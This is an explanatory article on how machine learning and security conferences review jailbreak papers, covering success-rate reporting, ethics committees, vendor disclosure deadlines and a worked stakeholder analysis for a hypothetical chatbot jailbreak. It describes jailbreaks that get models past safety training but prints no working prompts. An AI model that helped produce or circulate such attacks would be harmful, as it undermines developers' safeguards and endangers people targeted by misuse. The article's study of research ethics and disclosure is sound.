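# How machine learning and security conferences reviewed jailbreak papers

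## Jailbreak papers and how conferences review them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content, such as malware or instructions for making weapons, that the developer tried to block with safety training or with filters around the model. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on jailbreaks since 2023. Computer scientists publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences rather than in journals, so conference committees decide which attacks enter the literature and on what terms.

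The machine learning conferences covered here are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and, for work on language, the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The computer security conferences are the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P). All of them hide authors' names from reviewers, but their review practices have little else in common.

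### What the authors of a jailbreak paper claim

A typical paper describes a method for producing jailbreaks and reports how well it works. Researchers test the method on several models with a fixed set of harmful requests and report an attack success rate for each model, which is the share of requests that produce a response a judge marks as harmful. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model with grading instructions. The paper usually claims that the method has a higher success rate than earlier attacks, reaches the same rate with fewer resources, or still works against some defence.

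Suppose the model answers 62 of the 100 requests in the set and refuses the rest. A lenient judge counts every answer as a success, which gives a success rate of 62%. A stricter judge excludes 21 answers as too vague or too wrong to help anyone do harm, which gives a rate of 41% for the same attack on the same model.

Other choices also affect the success rate. If the model would have answered ten of those 62 requests with no attack at all, the attack accounts for only 52. If the attacker can try each request several times and needs only one success, the rate rises quickly. An attack that works one time in five will succeed at least once in five independent tries with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With only 100 requests, the usual 95% margin around 62% is nearly ten points either way, so a lead of three or four points over an older attack is little evidence that the newer one is better.

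A success rate also needs a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. An attack that requires a copy of the model's weights poses no direct danger to a commercial chatbot whose weights are secret, though it may matter a great deal for a model that anyone can download. For its 2026 symposium, USENIX asked authors to describe the attacker and the parts of the system under threat, and to explain how general and how practical the attack was. Practicality is the hardest of these to judge from a benchmark, because a method can score 90% and still be useless to a real attacker who could have found the same text with a search engine.

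### Review at the machine learning conferences

The machine learning conferences are very large. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. The chairs accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% (ICLR, 2026). ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the ACL conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in its May 2026 cycle alone.

The conferences receive too many submissions for a hand-picked committee to read, so they require authors to review. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, every paper with a qualified author must supply one as a reviewer. To qualify, an author must have published at one of a list of venues that covers machine learning, language, computer vision and robotics but includes no security conference. A researcher with ten papers at USENIX Security and none elsewhere therefore counts as a newcomer, and members of a team made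 up entirely of newcomers may submit only one paper each. The reviewers of a jailbreak paper at ICLR probably know more about training models than about reporting vulnerabilities.

These conferences use OpenReview, a website where authors upload papers and reviewers post their reports. Before full review, the chairs can reject a paper outright, which is called a desk rejection. They do this mostly on procedural grounds, such as when an ICLR submission reveals its authors' names or an ACL Rolling Review submission lacks a limitations section. ICLR's chairs desk-rejected 779 submissions in 2026, an unusually high number, partly because they rejected papers that cited nonexistent works.

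Each remaining paper goes to several reviewers and to an area chair, a more senior researcher who leads the discussion and recommends a decision. In its 2026 guide, ICLR asks reviewers to summarise the contribution, list strong and weak points, and recommend acceptance or rejection with reasons. They must also say whether the paper might violate the conference's Code of Ethics and, if so, why.

That form is ICLR's version of the ethics flag, a mark on a review form that sends a paper to separate ethics reviewers. At ACL Rolling Review, flagged papers go to an Ethics Advisory Committee. At NeurIPS (2026), ethics reviewers write comments that authors can answer, but cannot reject papers. Only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, and they reserve this for extreme cases.

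The authors then reply to the reviews. ICLR lets them upload a revised paper during about two weeks of public discussion, which anyone with an account can join. NeurIPS allows a written reply of up to 10,000 characters to each review, but no revised paper. At both conferences, the reviewers and area chair then hold a discussion that the authors can't see before the decision.

The ACL conferences separate reviewing from acceptance. ACL Rolling Review tells authors that it returns at least three reviews and a meta-review, which is the area chair's overall assessment, but does not accept or reject papers. Authors can then revise and resubmit the paper, or "commit" it with its reviews to a particular conference within six months. The chairs of that conference accept or reject it. A jailbreak paper at an ACL conference may therefore have gone through several rounds of review before that decision.

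A paper may also have appeared earlier at a non-archival workshop. Such workshop papers do not count as published, so ICLR and NeurIPS both let authors submit the same work. All the machine learning conferences let authors post preprints during review, as do USENIX Security and IEEE S&P. So the reviewers of a jailbreak paper may well be judging an attack that anyone can already download.

### Review at the security conferences

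Security conferences use conference software called HotCRP and keep both submissions and reviews confidential. The chairs recruit a programme committee to review the papers, and the conference publishes the members' names but not who reviewed which paper.

There are two submission cycles a year. For the first cycle of its 2027 symposium, USENIX set a submission deadline of August 25, 2026. On October 6 the committee was to send early rejections to papers with little chance, so that reviewers could spend their time on the others. The remaining authors had a week in November to write a rebuttal, and decisions were due on December 3. The second cycle repeats these steps from January. Authors rejected in the first cycle may not resubmit the paper in the second, and at IEEE S&P they must wait a full year from the date of submission. By then, the company behind a commercial chatbot may have replaced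 the model that the paper studied.

USENIX accepts some papers on condition that the authors make small changes, which it calls acceptance "on shepherd approval." A committee member, the shepherd, checks that the authors have made the changes, and in the current cycle has less than two weeks to do so. IEEE S&P has no conditional acceptance. It publishes a meta-review of under 500 words with each accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The shepherd removes concerns from the meta-review if the authors have dealt with them in the final version.

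Security conferences also check artifacts, meaning the code, prompts, data or models that a reader needs to verify a paper's results. USENIX accepts a paper only if its authors publicly release every submitted artifact that can safely be public, and a separate committee confirms that the links work. Authors can volunteer for a further check of whether the code runs and reproduces the results. IEEE S&P offers similar checks after acceptance. The release requirement is a problem for jailbreak papers because the artifact may be a file of working attacks. USENIX lets authors keep an artifact private because of the risk of misuse, provided they explain that risk.

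IEEE S&P has a research ethics committee, a group within the programme committee that examines any paper flagged for ethical questions and advises the chairs, who may then reject the paper. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues describe research ethics as a controversial and emotional subject among security researchers, and report mixed reactions to recent measures such as compulsory ethics sections.

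### Why the two traditions met

Security researchers treat a working attack on a deployed product as a vulnerability that someone is responsible for and can fix. Publishing the details before then helps criminals as well as everyone else. Researchers therefore practice coordinated disclosure, in which they first report the flaw privately to the company whose product is affected (vendor notification), then allow time for a fix and publish on an agreed date. Confidential review suits this process well because a committee can assess an unrepaired flaw without making it public. USENIX even lets researchers request an embargo on an accepted paper until the symposium opens.

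Machine learning researchers began studying attacks in a different setting. Long before chatbots, they were measuring how small changes to an image could fool a classifier. They usually attacked a research model on a standard dataset, so there was no vendor to notify, and their result was a score for the next paper to beat.

The two habits had begun to mix by the time jailbreak papers became common. The NeurIPS organisers warned in their *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) that a new adversarial attack might give malicious people an advantage, and said they would then expect defences or other mitigations, "as is standard in computer security". The comparison is slightly odd because many security researchers, though they do propose defences, would probably have named telling the vendor first. NeurIPS covers disclosure in its Code of Ethics, which directs authors who expose a security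 vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner.

A jailbreak can be both a security vulnerability and a scientific finding. A single paper may report attacks on a downloadable model, whose existing copies no company can recall, and on a commercial chatbot with a security team. The argument for treating the chatbot attack as a vulnerability is that the company could tighten its filters before the details are published. The argument against is that the weakness often lies in how such models are trained in general, so no single patch will fix it and delay mainly holds up people working on defences. The first argument is stronger when one prompt gets past one filter, which is much like an ordinary software bug. The second is stronger when a method works on models from several companies, because it then looks more like a scientific finding about all of them.

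ICLR posts reviews and lets outsiders comment weeks before any decision. Authors cannot delete a paper after the submission deadline. If they withdraw it, it stays online and their names appear on it at once. A team that realises halfway through review that it should have warned a company therefore cannot remove its attack from public view. At a security conference, the same team could still withdraw the paper without making the attack public, at least early on, as long as it had not posted a preprint.

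### What the public record can and cannot show

These differences decide how much an outsider can learn about the treatment of jailbreak papers.

| Conference or system | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Reviews and public discussion are open | Paper, reviews and authors' names are open; papers withdrawn after the deadline stay up too |
| NeurIPS | Reviews, meta-reviews and discussion with authors are open | Closed, unless the authors opt in within two weeks of the decision |
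| ACL Rolling Review | Reviews are closed, apart from those donated with consent | Closed; donated material comes out two years after submission |
| IEEE S&P | A short meta-review appears in the paper | Closed |
| USENIX Security and CCS | Reviews are closed | Closed |

Only ICLR lets anyone compare its accepted jailbreak papers with all the rejected ones and read the reviews of each. Its chairs defend this policy by arguing that authors who ask for reviewers' time should be willing to put their names to their papers whatever the outcome. The final discussion between reviewers and area chairs is still private. During the 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview to collect and publish the identities of authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The chairs brought in new area chairs and reset every score to its value before the authors'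 replies, so the 2026 scores don't show whether those replies changed reviewers' minds.

At NeurIPS, the visible rejections come from authors who chose to show them, so those papers may not be typical. Fewer reviews are public for ACL conferences, with the exceptions of EMNLP 2023 and a voluntary collection called ARR-DC. EMNLP 2023 released reviews for accepted papers and for rejected papers whose authors agreed, but not for papers that had come through Rolling Review. ARR-DC publishes reviews only if both authors and reviewers consent. Its organisers acknowledge that earlier donations leaned towards papers with better scores, and they have since changed the procedure to correct this.

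For the security conferences, outsiders can read the accepted papers, including anything their authors wrote about ethics and disclosure, and at IEEE S&P the meta-reviews. They can't see the rejected submissions, so unless the organisers release figures, they can't work out what share of jailbreak papers these conferences reject or how often ethics is the reason. If every jailbreak paper published at one conference reported that its authors had notified the vendor, an outsider couldn't tell whether the committee had rejected teams that hadn't, whether those teams had submitted elsewhere, or whether they had read the rules and emailed the vendor the week before the deadline.

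## Ethics committees and disclosure at IEEE Security and Privacy and at CCS

Until 2013, none of the leading security conferences mentioned research ethics in its call for papers. Hantke and colleagues traced the change through old calls and interviews with people who had run the conferences. In the 2000s, programme committees were small enough to discuss every submission in one room, so a member who disliked how the data had been obtained could object before the vote. The arguments then were mostly about personal data leaked by others and about botnets (networks of hijacked computers), including whether it was acceptable for a researcher to infiltrate one to study it.

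Those arguments led to the Menlo Report of 2012, a statement of ethical principles for research on information and communication technology. The conferences were slow to take it up. USENIX Security added a single sentence on ethics to its call in 2013. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), another of the field's four leading conferences, followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. The first call to cite the Menlo Report was IEEE S&P's for 2022, which followed a scandal at that conference.

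### The "Hypocrite Commits" paper

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota submitted a paper on whether an attacker could get a vulnerability into open-source software by hiding it in a small, helpful-looking fix. For the study, they sent patches from anonymous Gmail accounts to Linux kernel developers, who did not know they were part of an experiment.

IEEE S&P (2021) later published an account of how its committee had handled the paper. Two of the four reviewers voted to accept it and the other two leaned that way, which put it in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly raised a possible ethical concern in a review, but nobody followed it up. The committee met only online because of the pandemic, and its procedure gave the least discussion to papers that all the reviewers liked, so it didn't discuss this one at the meeting.

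Outsiders objected after the authors tweeted their abstract in November 2020. The chairs asked the authors to consult their university's institutional review board (IRB), which oversees research on human subjects. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the chairs kept the paper. In April 2021 another project by the same group caused a second controversy, and this time the whole committee investigated. It concluded that the authors had told the IRB too little about the experiment and that the study had broken the Menlo principles on consent and on weighing harm against benefit. The technical evidence was also weak, because the kernel developers had accepted none of the three patches that contained bugs. The chairs were preparing a vote on retraction when Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, writing that they had studied the kernel community without proper consent.

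The committee's remarks about IRBs apply directly to jailbreak studies, although these have little in common with this one because they usually deceive a model and not a person. Many countries don't require IRBs, and the committee warned that a board may know nothing about issues like vulnerability disclosure. If an IRB looks only for human subjects, it could clear a team that sends harmful requests to a chatbot and never ask whether the team has told the company.

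The committee promised a standing ethics committee for 2022, modeled on the ethics review that ICLR, a machine learning conference, had recently introduced. Authors and reviewers would both get a box to tick, and the new body could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit. The research ethics committee that IEEE S&P announced in its 2022 call, and still has, is weaker because it can only advise the chairs. USENIX Security set up its own version the same year with 15 experienced reviewers, and NDSS followed in 2025.

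Nine of the 20 people whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed brought up "Hypocrite Commits" when explaining the change. One senior researcher thought the paper was only a catalyst and gave more weight to a wider rise in ethical sensitivity after the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement. Growth also matters, because submissions have more than doubled since 2020 and a committee that can't discuss every paper needs another way to find the ones that require discussion.

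### What happens to a flagged paper

Chairs of research ethics committees described the usual procedure to Hantke and colleagues:

1. A reviewer marks the paper on the review form as needing ethical scrutiny.
2. One or two members of the ethics committee read it and assess how the authors dealt with the problem.
3. They put questions to the authors through HotCRP and try to settle whatever is still open.
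4. They send a recommendation to the programme chairs, who make the decision.

The chairs can also publish a paper with a statement about its ethics, instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. USENIX did this with a paper that its 2023 programme committee reviewed. Its committees recognised the technical contribution but found that some of the experiments raised significant ethical concerns, and they consulted every member of the ethics committee who had no conflict of interest. Interviewees disagreed about such statements. Supporters said that the statements make the decision transparent and discourage similar work. One objection was that people often read the preprint, which doesn't carry the statement. That would be a serious weakness for a jailbreak paper, because anyone can take the attack from the preprint.

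Failure to notify a vendor is one of the easier problems for an ethics committee because authors can often fix it by contacting the company during the rebuttal. They cannot undo the mistreatment of participants in a finished experiment. Interviewees generally wanted committees to reject a paper only as a last resort, after its authors had had a chance to respond. One ethics chair, however, supported rejecting papers over missing disclosure if the call for papers had stated the requirement, since authors are responsible for reading it.

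The ethics committee sees a jailbreak paper only if a reviewer flags it, and the reviewers may all be too absorbed in its success rates to do so. One interviewee suggested that the committee should also examine a random sample of unflagged papers. The committee also sees a study only after it is finished. This is a bigger drawback for experiments on people than for jailbreaks, because much of the possible harm from jailbreak research comes from publication, which the committee can still influence.

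Track chairs have the main role in ethics review at CCS, which has no central ethics committee. In 2026 the conference divided its programme into ten tracks, each run as a small conference with its own chairs and reviewers. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* named three chairs for the track on the security and privacy of machine learning, where most jailbreak papers belong. These chairs know the subject, so they are unlikely to mistake a well-known weakness for a dangerous discovery, but CCS didn't choose them for their knowledge of ethics. Chairs of different tracks may also reach different decisions on similar cases. Separate committees don't guarantee consistency either. One interviewee had seen one of the four leading conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

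### Do written rules make authors think?

Hantke and colleagues published their study at CCS 2026. They coded every ethics-related passage in 99 calls for papers from the four conferences and in 12 messages from USENIX chairs, and examined 37 review forms from 2019 onwards. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they interviewed ten senior researchers, nearly all of whom had chaired a programme or ethics committee, and ten junior ones, most of them doctoral students. They also counted the papers published at these conferences from 2000 to 2024 that contained at least one term such as "ethical considerations", "IRB approval" or "Menlo Report".

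Such terms hardly appeared before 2010. By 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers:

| Conference | Share of 2024 papers with an ethics term |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 28.3% |
| IEEE S&P | 23.0% |
| NDSS | 20.7% |
| CCS | 16.5% |

The order may reflect the conferences' rules, since USENIX Security was the first to mention ethics in its call and CCS is the only one without a committee. It may also reflect the different mixes of papers they publish, because a conference with more studies of human users will mention review boards more often. Hantke and colleagues looked for a clear shift after the Menlo Report and after each conference's first mention of ethics, but found none.

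The count is also a poor guide to jailbreak papers in particular. The search list has no term for disclosure, so a paper whose authors warned three companies and said so would not count unless it also used a listed phrase. A paper that mentioned "ethical implications" once would count even if its authors had warned nobody.

The interviews are more informative about how authors respond to rules. More than half of interviewees said writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work, and one programme chair observed that the worst problems come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to them. That is the best argument for requiring an ethics section from everyone, as USENIX Security did in 2025. But another chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the new requirement, mainly because the organisers had desk-rejected papers for breaking it. Two junior researchers said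 they had copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared strict ethics rules to strict password rules, which led people to reuse weak passwords.

Twenty volunteers can't show how common this is, and the study did not include researchers who had never published at these conferences. The two admissions are still worth taking seriously because they are embarrassing, and people who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about the subject more than most. Hantke and colleagues nevertheless favoured mandatory sections, with clearly defined exceptions. They suggested a short checklist for authors to certify that their paper doesn't need a discussion.

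Researchers submitting jailbreak papers can easily meet a requirement to "discuss ethics" with borrowed sentences about balancing risks and benefits. A requirement to tell the vendor by a certain date is harder to satisfy with text alone, because they must actually send the message. Interviewees regarded disclosure as the area where security researchers had the most experience and could write the firmest rules. Some still wanted exceptions, for instance when a vendor had previously broken an agreement about when to publish.

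### The disclosure deadline at IEEE S&P

In its calls for papers for 2022 and 2025, IEEE S&P said that telling vendors about a vulnerability 45 to 90 days before publication was consistent with authors' ethical obligations. Authors had to describe what they had done or planned to do about the vulnerability, but they didn't have to contact anyone before submitting.

IEEE S&P changed its disclosure rule for 2026. That year's *Call for Papers* strongly recommends that authors disclose before they submit. Those who haven't must explain why, set out a plan, and tell the vendor by the rebuttal deadline. Anyone who can't meet that deadline has to email the chairs, who grant longer delays only in exceptional situations. The call no longer gives a range of days.

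The deadline exists because IEEE S&P has no conditional acceptance, so the committee can't accept a paper on condition that the authors notify the vendor afterwards. Reviewers have to decide based on what they know at submission and rebuttal, and the call for papers allows them to reject a paper for missing disclosure.

In the first 2026 cycle, papers were due on June 5, 2025, and rebuttals on August 25. Authors learned of acceptances on September 9, and final versions were due on October 17, for immediate publication. A team with a jailbreak for a commercial chatbot that waited until August 25 to contact the company would have given it 53 days before the final version was due, which is still within the old range. Waiting for acceptance would have left the company 38 days. In the second cycle, the figures are 59 and 39 days. So the new rule does not necessarily give vendors more time than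 the old guideline did. Its main effect is to stop authors from making the warning depend on acceptance.

The disclosure deadline left a gap, however, for papers rejected early. IEEE S&P sent out its early rejections on July 21, five weeks before rebuttals were due. Those teams had not yet reached the disclosure deadline, and the conference had no further decision on their papers that it could use to enforce it. Their attacks might work just as well as those in accepted papers.

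The rule covers software flaws, hardware weaknesses and "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems". The call doesn't mention jailbreaks there, but a successful attack on a public chatbot fits the wording. According to the call, disclosure will help protect users in nearly every case. This reasoning doesn't depend on a complete repair, so the objection that no single patch will fix a jailbreak has less force here. A company that can't retrain its model in 53 days may still be able to add a filter or watch for the attack.

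The 2026 call for IEEE S&P lists attacks on machine learning systems only as a topic of interest, with no special threat-model or disclosure requirement. Every paper must have a section headed "Ethics considerations", which doesn't count towards the page limit and may consist of the word "None". IEEE S&P adopted a mandatory ethics section a year after USENIX Security, and its version requires much less from authors who think they have nothing to report.

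For 2027, IEEE S&P has kept the disclosure deadline but moved the ethics statement to a field on the submission form. If a paper is accepted, its authors add the section to the final version. Authors may still write "None", but the organisers now encourage them to explain how they reached that conclusion, because reviewers find an unexplained "None" harder to judge.

Two new passages in the 2027 call matter more for jailbreak research. Authors who test or exploit live systems they don't own must discuss how they limited harm and disruption, including wasted resources. This seems to apply to a team that sends thousands of harmful requests to a company's servers. Authors who develop new tools, including "new modes of attack", must discuss in detail whether and how someone could use them for harm. A jailbreak paper that tests only a downloaded model involves no live system, but the second passage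 still applies if the method is new. A separate rule requires anyone who studies generative AI to disclose and justify that choice on the submission form, and authors who ignore it risk desk rejection.

### What CCS asks of an attack paper

In its *Call for Papers* for the second cycle of 2026, ACM CCS requires an "Ethical Considerations" appendix only from papers with potential ethical concerns, and tells authors who are in doubt to include one. Its examples of such papers include analysis of real-world vulnerabilities, so it would be unwise to omit the appendix from a paper about an attack on a commercial chatbot. The chairs can desk-reject a paper that lacks a required appendix.

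The appendix should weigh risks against benefits and explain how the authors reduced harm. The call mentions responsible disclosure as one way to do that but doesn't set a date for notifying vendors. For detailed guidance, CCS follows the ethics policy that USENIX Security wrote for 2026, so authors have to consult another conference's rules but don't have to learn a fourth set of standards. Half of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that the rules change from year to year even at the same conference.

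| | IEEE S&P 2025 | IEEE S&P 2026 | IEEE S&P 2027 | CCS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to tell the vendor | 45 to 90 days before publication | By the rebuttal deadline | By the rebuttal deadline | No date in the call; USENIX policy for guidance |
| Ethics statement | Discussion of steps taken on any vulnerability | Section in every paper, which may say "None" | Field on the submission form, then a section in accepted papers | Appendix if there are potential concerns |
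| Who examines concerns | Research ethics committee | Research ethics committee | Research ethics committee | Track chairs |

CCS sets more specific scientific requirements than IEEE S&P. Papers in its machine learning track must normally include a threat model that covers the same points as the one USENIX asks for, including how general and practical the attack is. Authors who think their paper doesn't need one must justify that when they choose the track. The chairs treat collections of examples and "trial-and-error probes" as out of scope. This would exclude a paper that only lists prompts that happened to work on one chatbot, many of which could be found after 2023.

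The demand for generality complicates disclosure in a way the call doesn't discuss. To show that an attack isn't limited to one model, authors will usually test it on several, often from different companies, so stronger evidence means more vendors to notify. The vendors may need different amounts of time to respond, and once one publicly describes its fix, the others lose some of their protection.

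CCS also requires every paper to have an "Open Science" appendix listing the artifacts that reviewers need and how to get them. Authors may withhold an artifact if they justify doing so, and the accepted reasons include disclosure concerns and the danger of releasing "adversarial methods" too early. The organisers encourage these authors to supply a partial or redacted version. For example, a jailbreak team could share its scoring code and a sample of model responses but withhold the working prompts. Reviewers who find the justification unconvincing may decide they can't evaluate the main claim and reject the paper.

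### The theft of 500 submissions

All these rules allow a period in which reviewers know about an attack but the vendor may not. At IEEE S&P 2026, up to 81 days could pass between submission and the latest date for notification in the first cycle, and up to 96 in the second. This is reasonable only if the submission system keeps papers secret.

Kohler (2026), writing on behalf of HotCRP in *Security notice 202601*, reported that on January 16, 2026, two days after the first CCS deadline, an attacker exploited a flaw in the system's programming interface and downloaded the PDFs and attachments of about 500 CCS submissions. Any author with an account could have done the same, but the method didn't allow an attacker to choose a particular paper. The attacker could not see reviews or the names of authors or reviewers. HotCRP had introduced the flaw in a development version in October 2025. Its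 investigation found no sign of bulk downloads from other conferences.

On the same day, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL privately reported a second and potentially worse flaw in HotCRP that could have let an attacker run code on the server. The flaw had been in the software since April 2024. Kohler fixed both flaws and thanked the researchers for their responsible disclosure.

ACM CCS (2026) contacted the affected authors that day and published a notice on January 27. The theft happened before the chairs assigned any papers to reviewers, so the review went ahead as planned. The chairs kept a timestamped copy of the stolen files in case authors later suspected that someone had taken their ideas. Neither notice mentions the danger to vendors whose unpatched vulnerabilities the papers described.

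It isn't known how many of the 500 papers contained a working attack on a deployed system, or whether anyone used one. CCS sent out its first-cycle decisions on April 9. If a team with a stolen jailbreak paper had kept to its plan of telling the company only after acceptance, the thief would have had the attack for 83 days before the company heard of it. Authors who needed a minor revision had until June 5 to get it approved, so waiting for that approval could have extended the gap to 140 days.

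Even if the affected authors had emailed the vendor the afternoon CCS told them about the theft, the company would have started work on a fix only after the attack had leaked. Notifying it a month before submitting would have given it a month's head start, with little disadvantage to the team, since IEEE S&P allows authors to contact vendors during review and CCS names disclosure as a way to reduce harm. The case for early notification is weaker for authors who had already posted a preprint, because the thief could have read that anyway. For everyone else, a submission server is one more place from which an attack can leak, as happened at CCS.

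## USENIX Security's ethics rules from 2025 to 2027

For its 2026 symposium, USENIX Security expected authors to tell the vendor about a vulnerability before submitting the paper. This was earlier than IEEE S&P or CCS required, and USENIX Security itself had asked for much less in 2025. Its call for 2027 contains no disclosure rule, and the ethics section, which had been required for two years, is now optional.

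### The missing ethics sections of 2025

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) required every paper at the 2025 symposium to discuss ethics, even if its authors thought the subject didn't apply to them. Authors had to argue that the whole project was ethical, from the first experiment to publication. The discussion could be short, and it shared one extra page with a statement about artifacts.

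Authors also had to attest on the submission site that they had read the conference's ethics material, that they believed both the research and their plans for it were ethical, and that the paper had a clearly marked ethics section. A companion document offered advice, but USENIX didn't require authors to follow it precisely.

Many authors missed the new requirement. According to Hantke and colleagues, USENIX rejected over 20% of first-cycle submissions, primarily because they had no ethics section. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the chairs' figures for the year. The chairs administratively rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second.

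The 20% is therefore a share of all papers submitted in the first cycle. It counts papers that the chairs turned away for any breach of the submission policies, which also covered matters such as page limits and anonymity. The chairs' total doesn't separate out the papers with missing ethics sections, but if "primarily" means more than half, they account for at least 123 of the 245.

These were rejections over paperwork. A team that had warned a chatbot company months earlier but forgot the section could lose its place.

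The new rules still seem to have made a large difference. For the previous symposium, USENIX (2024) reported 2,176 valid submissions and 100 more that the chairs desk-rejected for breaking the policies, a rate of 4.4%. The rate also fell between the two 2025 cycles. If 245 papers made up more than 20% of the first cycle's submissions, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 and the second had more than 1,160, so the second-cycle rate was at most about 9%.

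In the first cycle, authors could discuss ethics in the body of the paper or on the extra page, but for the second, USENIX wanted a separate section titled "Ethics considerations" immediately before the references. Fewer authors broke this stricter rule, so most of those caught in the first cycle had probably just not noticed the earlier one.

### The stakeholder analysis of 2026

USENIX's ethics guidance changed from advice in 2025 to something close to a set of instructions for 2026. The conference moved the ethics discussion to an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations", and the chairs could desk-reject a paper if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named. Authors still had to make the three attestations, and now also had to confirm that the appendix complied with the conference's ethics guidelines.

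By default, the appendix had to contain a stakeholder-based ethics analysis, though authors could justify another approach. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) offers one explanation for why security papers often treat ethics poorly, which is that their authors may not be aware of what the work could lead to. Listing the people affected is a fairly direct remedy for that. The analysis has four parts:

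1. Stakeholders. Authors identify everyone whom the research might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself.
2. Impacts. For each stakeholder, they consider harm from the experiments and harm from publication, now and in the future. They count violations of rights as well as tangible damage, and state which ethical principles they applied.
3. Mitigations. They describe what they did to reduce each harm, and which harms remain.
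4. Decision. They explain why they went ahead with the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it.

Suppose that in May 2025 a professor and two doctoral students discover a jailbreak on a model they have downloaded. A few trials suggest that it also works on a company's commercial chatbot. They would like to send the chatbot 400 harmful requests, ten times each, and submit a paper in August. Their analysis might begin like this:

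| Stakeholder | Harm from the experiments | Harm from publication | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Computing costs, and staff time if the traffic sets off an alarm | Misuse of its product, and the cost of a fix | Do most tests on the downloaded model; send the chatbot 500 queries, not 4,000; report the jailbreak in May |
| Other users of the chatbot | Slightly slower service | A hasty new filter that refuses legitimate questions | Spread the queries over a week; send the company harmless requests that a crude filter would block |
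| Possible victims of misuse | None, if the responses stay private | Fraud or harassment by people who copy the attack | Store the responses securely; withhold the working prompts |
| The two students | Hours of reading disturbing text | Trouble with the company over its terms of service | Let either student refuse the grading work without penalty |
| Developers of similar models | None | The same jailbreak may work on their products | Notify them too |

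The team then has to apply ethical principles, and USENIX suggests starting with the four in the Menlo Report: beneficence, respect for persons, justice, and respect for law and public interest. Beneficence means weighing harms against benefits, and here it mostly supports a small test on the live chatbot. Respect for persons counts against requesting threatening messages about a real politician, because the experiment would produce them, and on a rights-based view no amount of useful data makes up for that. The team can use an invented name instead.

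Justice is harder to satisfy because the researchers get a publication and the company gets a free security test, while the people who might receive a scam email get little of the benefit and much of the risk. The team can reduce that risk by withholding its prompts, but a capable reader might rebuild the attack from the description of the method, and downloaded copies of the model will stay vulnerable. The authors have to list these as unmitigated harms.

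The live test is justified only if the downloaded model can't answer the research question. A team studying how models learn to refuse may not need the chatbot, but a live test is the only way to find out whether the company's filters stop the attack.

Whether to publish depends on what has happened by August. Suppose the company has blocked the team's exact prompts but not the general method. If people already share similar jailbreaks online, publishing the method gives attackers little and helps others build defences. Publishing could easily do more harm than good if the attack is new, needs few resources and reliably produces dangerous instructions. USENIX tells authors and reviewers to accept that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it once finished.

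Authors may not justify a procedure just by citing an earlier jailbreak paper that used it, because that paper's circumstances may have been different. Approval from an institutional review board doesn't replace the ethics analysis either. USENIX Security also tells authors to ask how someone outside the project would judge it, and not to choose a conclusion first and then look for an argument to support it.

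That last instruction is hard to enforce. A team that first opens the guidelines in August has already run its experiments and wants to publish them, so it will probably conclude that it was right to do both. The analysis is much more useful in May, when the team can still cut 4,000 queries to 500. One page is also too short to cover five stakeholders, two sets of harms and USENIX's specific questions about disclosure and live systems in much detail.

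### Telling the vendor before submission

Under the 2026 disclosure rule, USENIX expects researchers to "disclose vulnerabilities as soon as they are discovered", "absent strong and convincing reasons otherwise". The committee may reject a paper if its authors haven't disclosed the vulnerability before submission and don't give a convincing ethical argument for the delay.

The explicit threat of rejection is thus tied to the submission date, not the date of discovery. A team that found a jailbreak in May and emailed the company the day before the August deadline would have ignored the expectation, but the threat wouldn't apply. Reviewers could still object on general ethical grounds if they could work out from the paper when the team found the jailbreak.

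USENIX wants researchers to report vulnerabilities to the vendor early as well as privately, because a delay leaves the vendor less time to fix the problem and attackers may find it independently in the meantime. This risk seems especially relevant to jailbreaks, because anyone with an account can look for them.

Under this rule, a company that heard about a jailbreak on the submission deadline for the first 2026 cycle, August 26, 2025, had 142 days before the final version was due on January 15, 2026. At IEEE S&P, the equivalent period was 53 days if the authors waited until its deadline. If the USENIX authors also asked for an embargo until the symposium opened on August 12, 2026, the company had 351 days. These figures assume that the authors didn't post a preprint before then.

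The timing also closes the gap that IEEE S&P left for papers rejected early, because authors should already have contacted the vendor by the time the USENIX committee sent out its early rejections. Someone who broke into the submission system would also find only attacks that the companies should already have known about.

A jailbreak team might want to finish its tests before reporting the attack, because it can't measure the attack's success rate if the company blocks it. USENIX requires an argument that the delay is in the interest of users or of people in general, so the team's need for data isn't enough. A better argument would be that two more weeks of testing would show the company which of its models were affected and lead to a more complete fix. This might justify a delay of two weeks, but probably not one of three months.

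For vulnerabilities that are widespread or that many organisations have to fix, USENIX suggests contacting a coordinating body such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, instead of or as well as each company. This could suit a jailbreak that works on models from several developers. Authors always have to state whom they told and what the outcome was, even if the company never replied.

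### Experiments on a live chatbot

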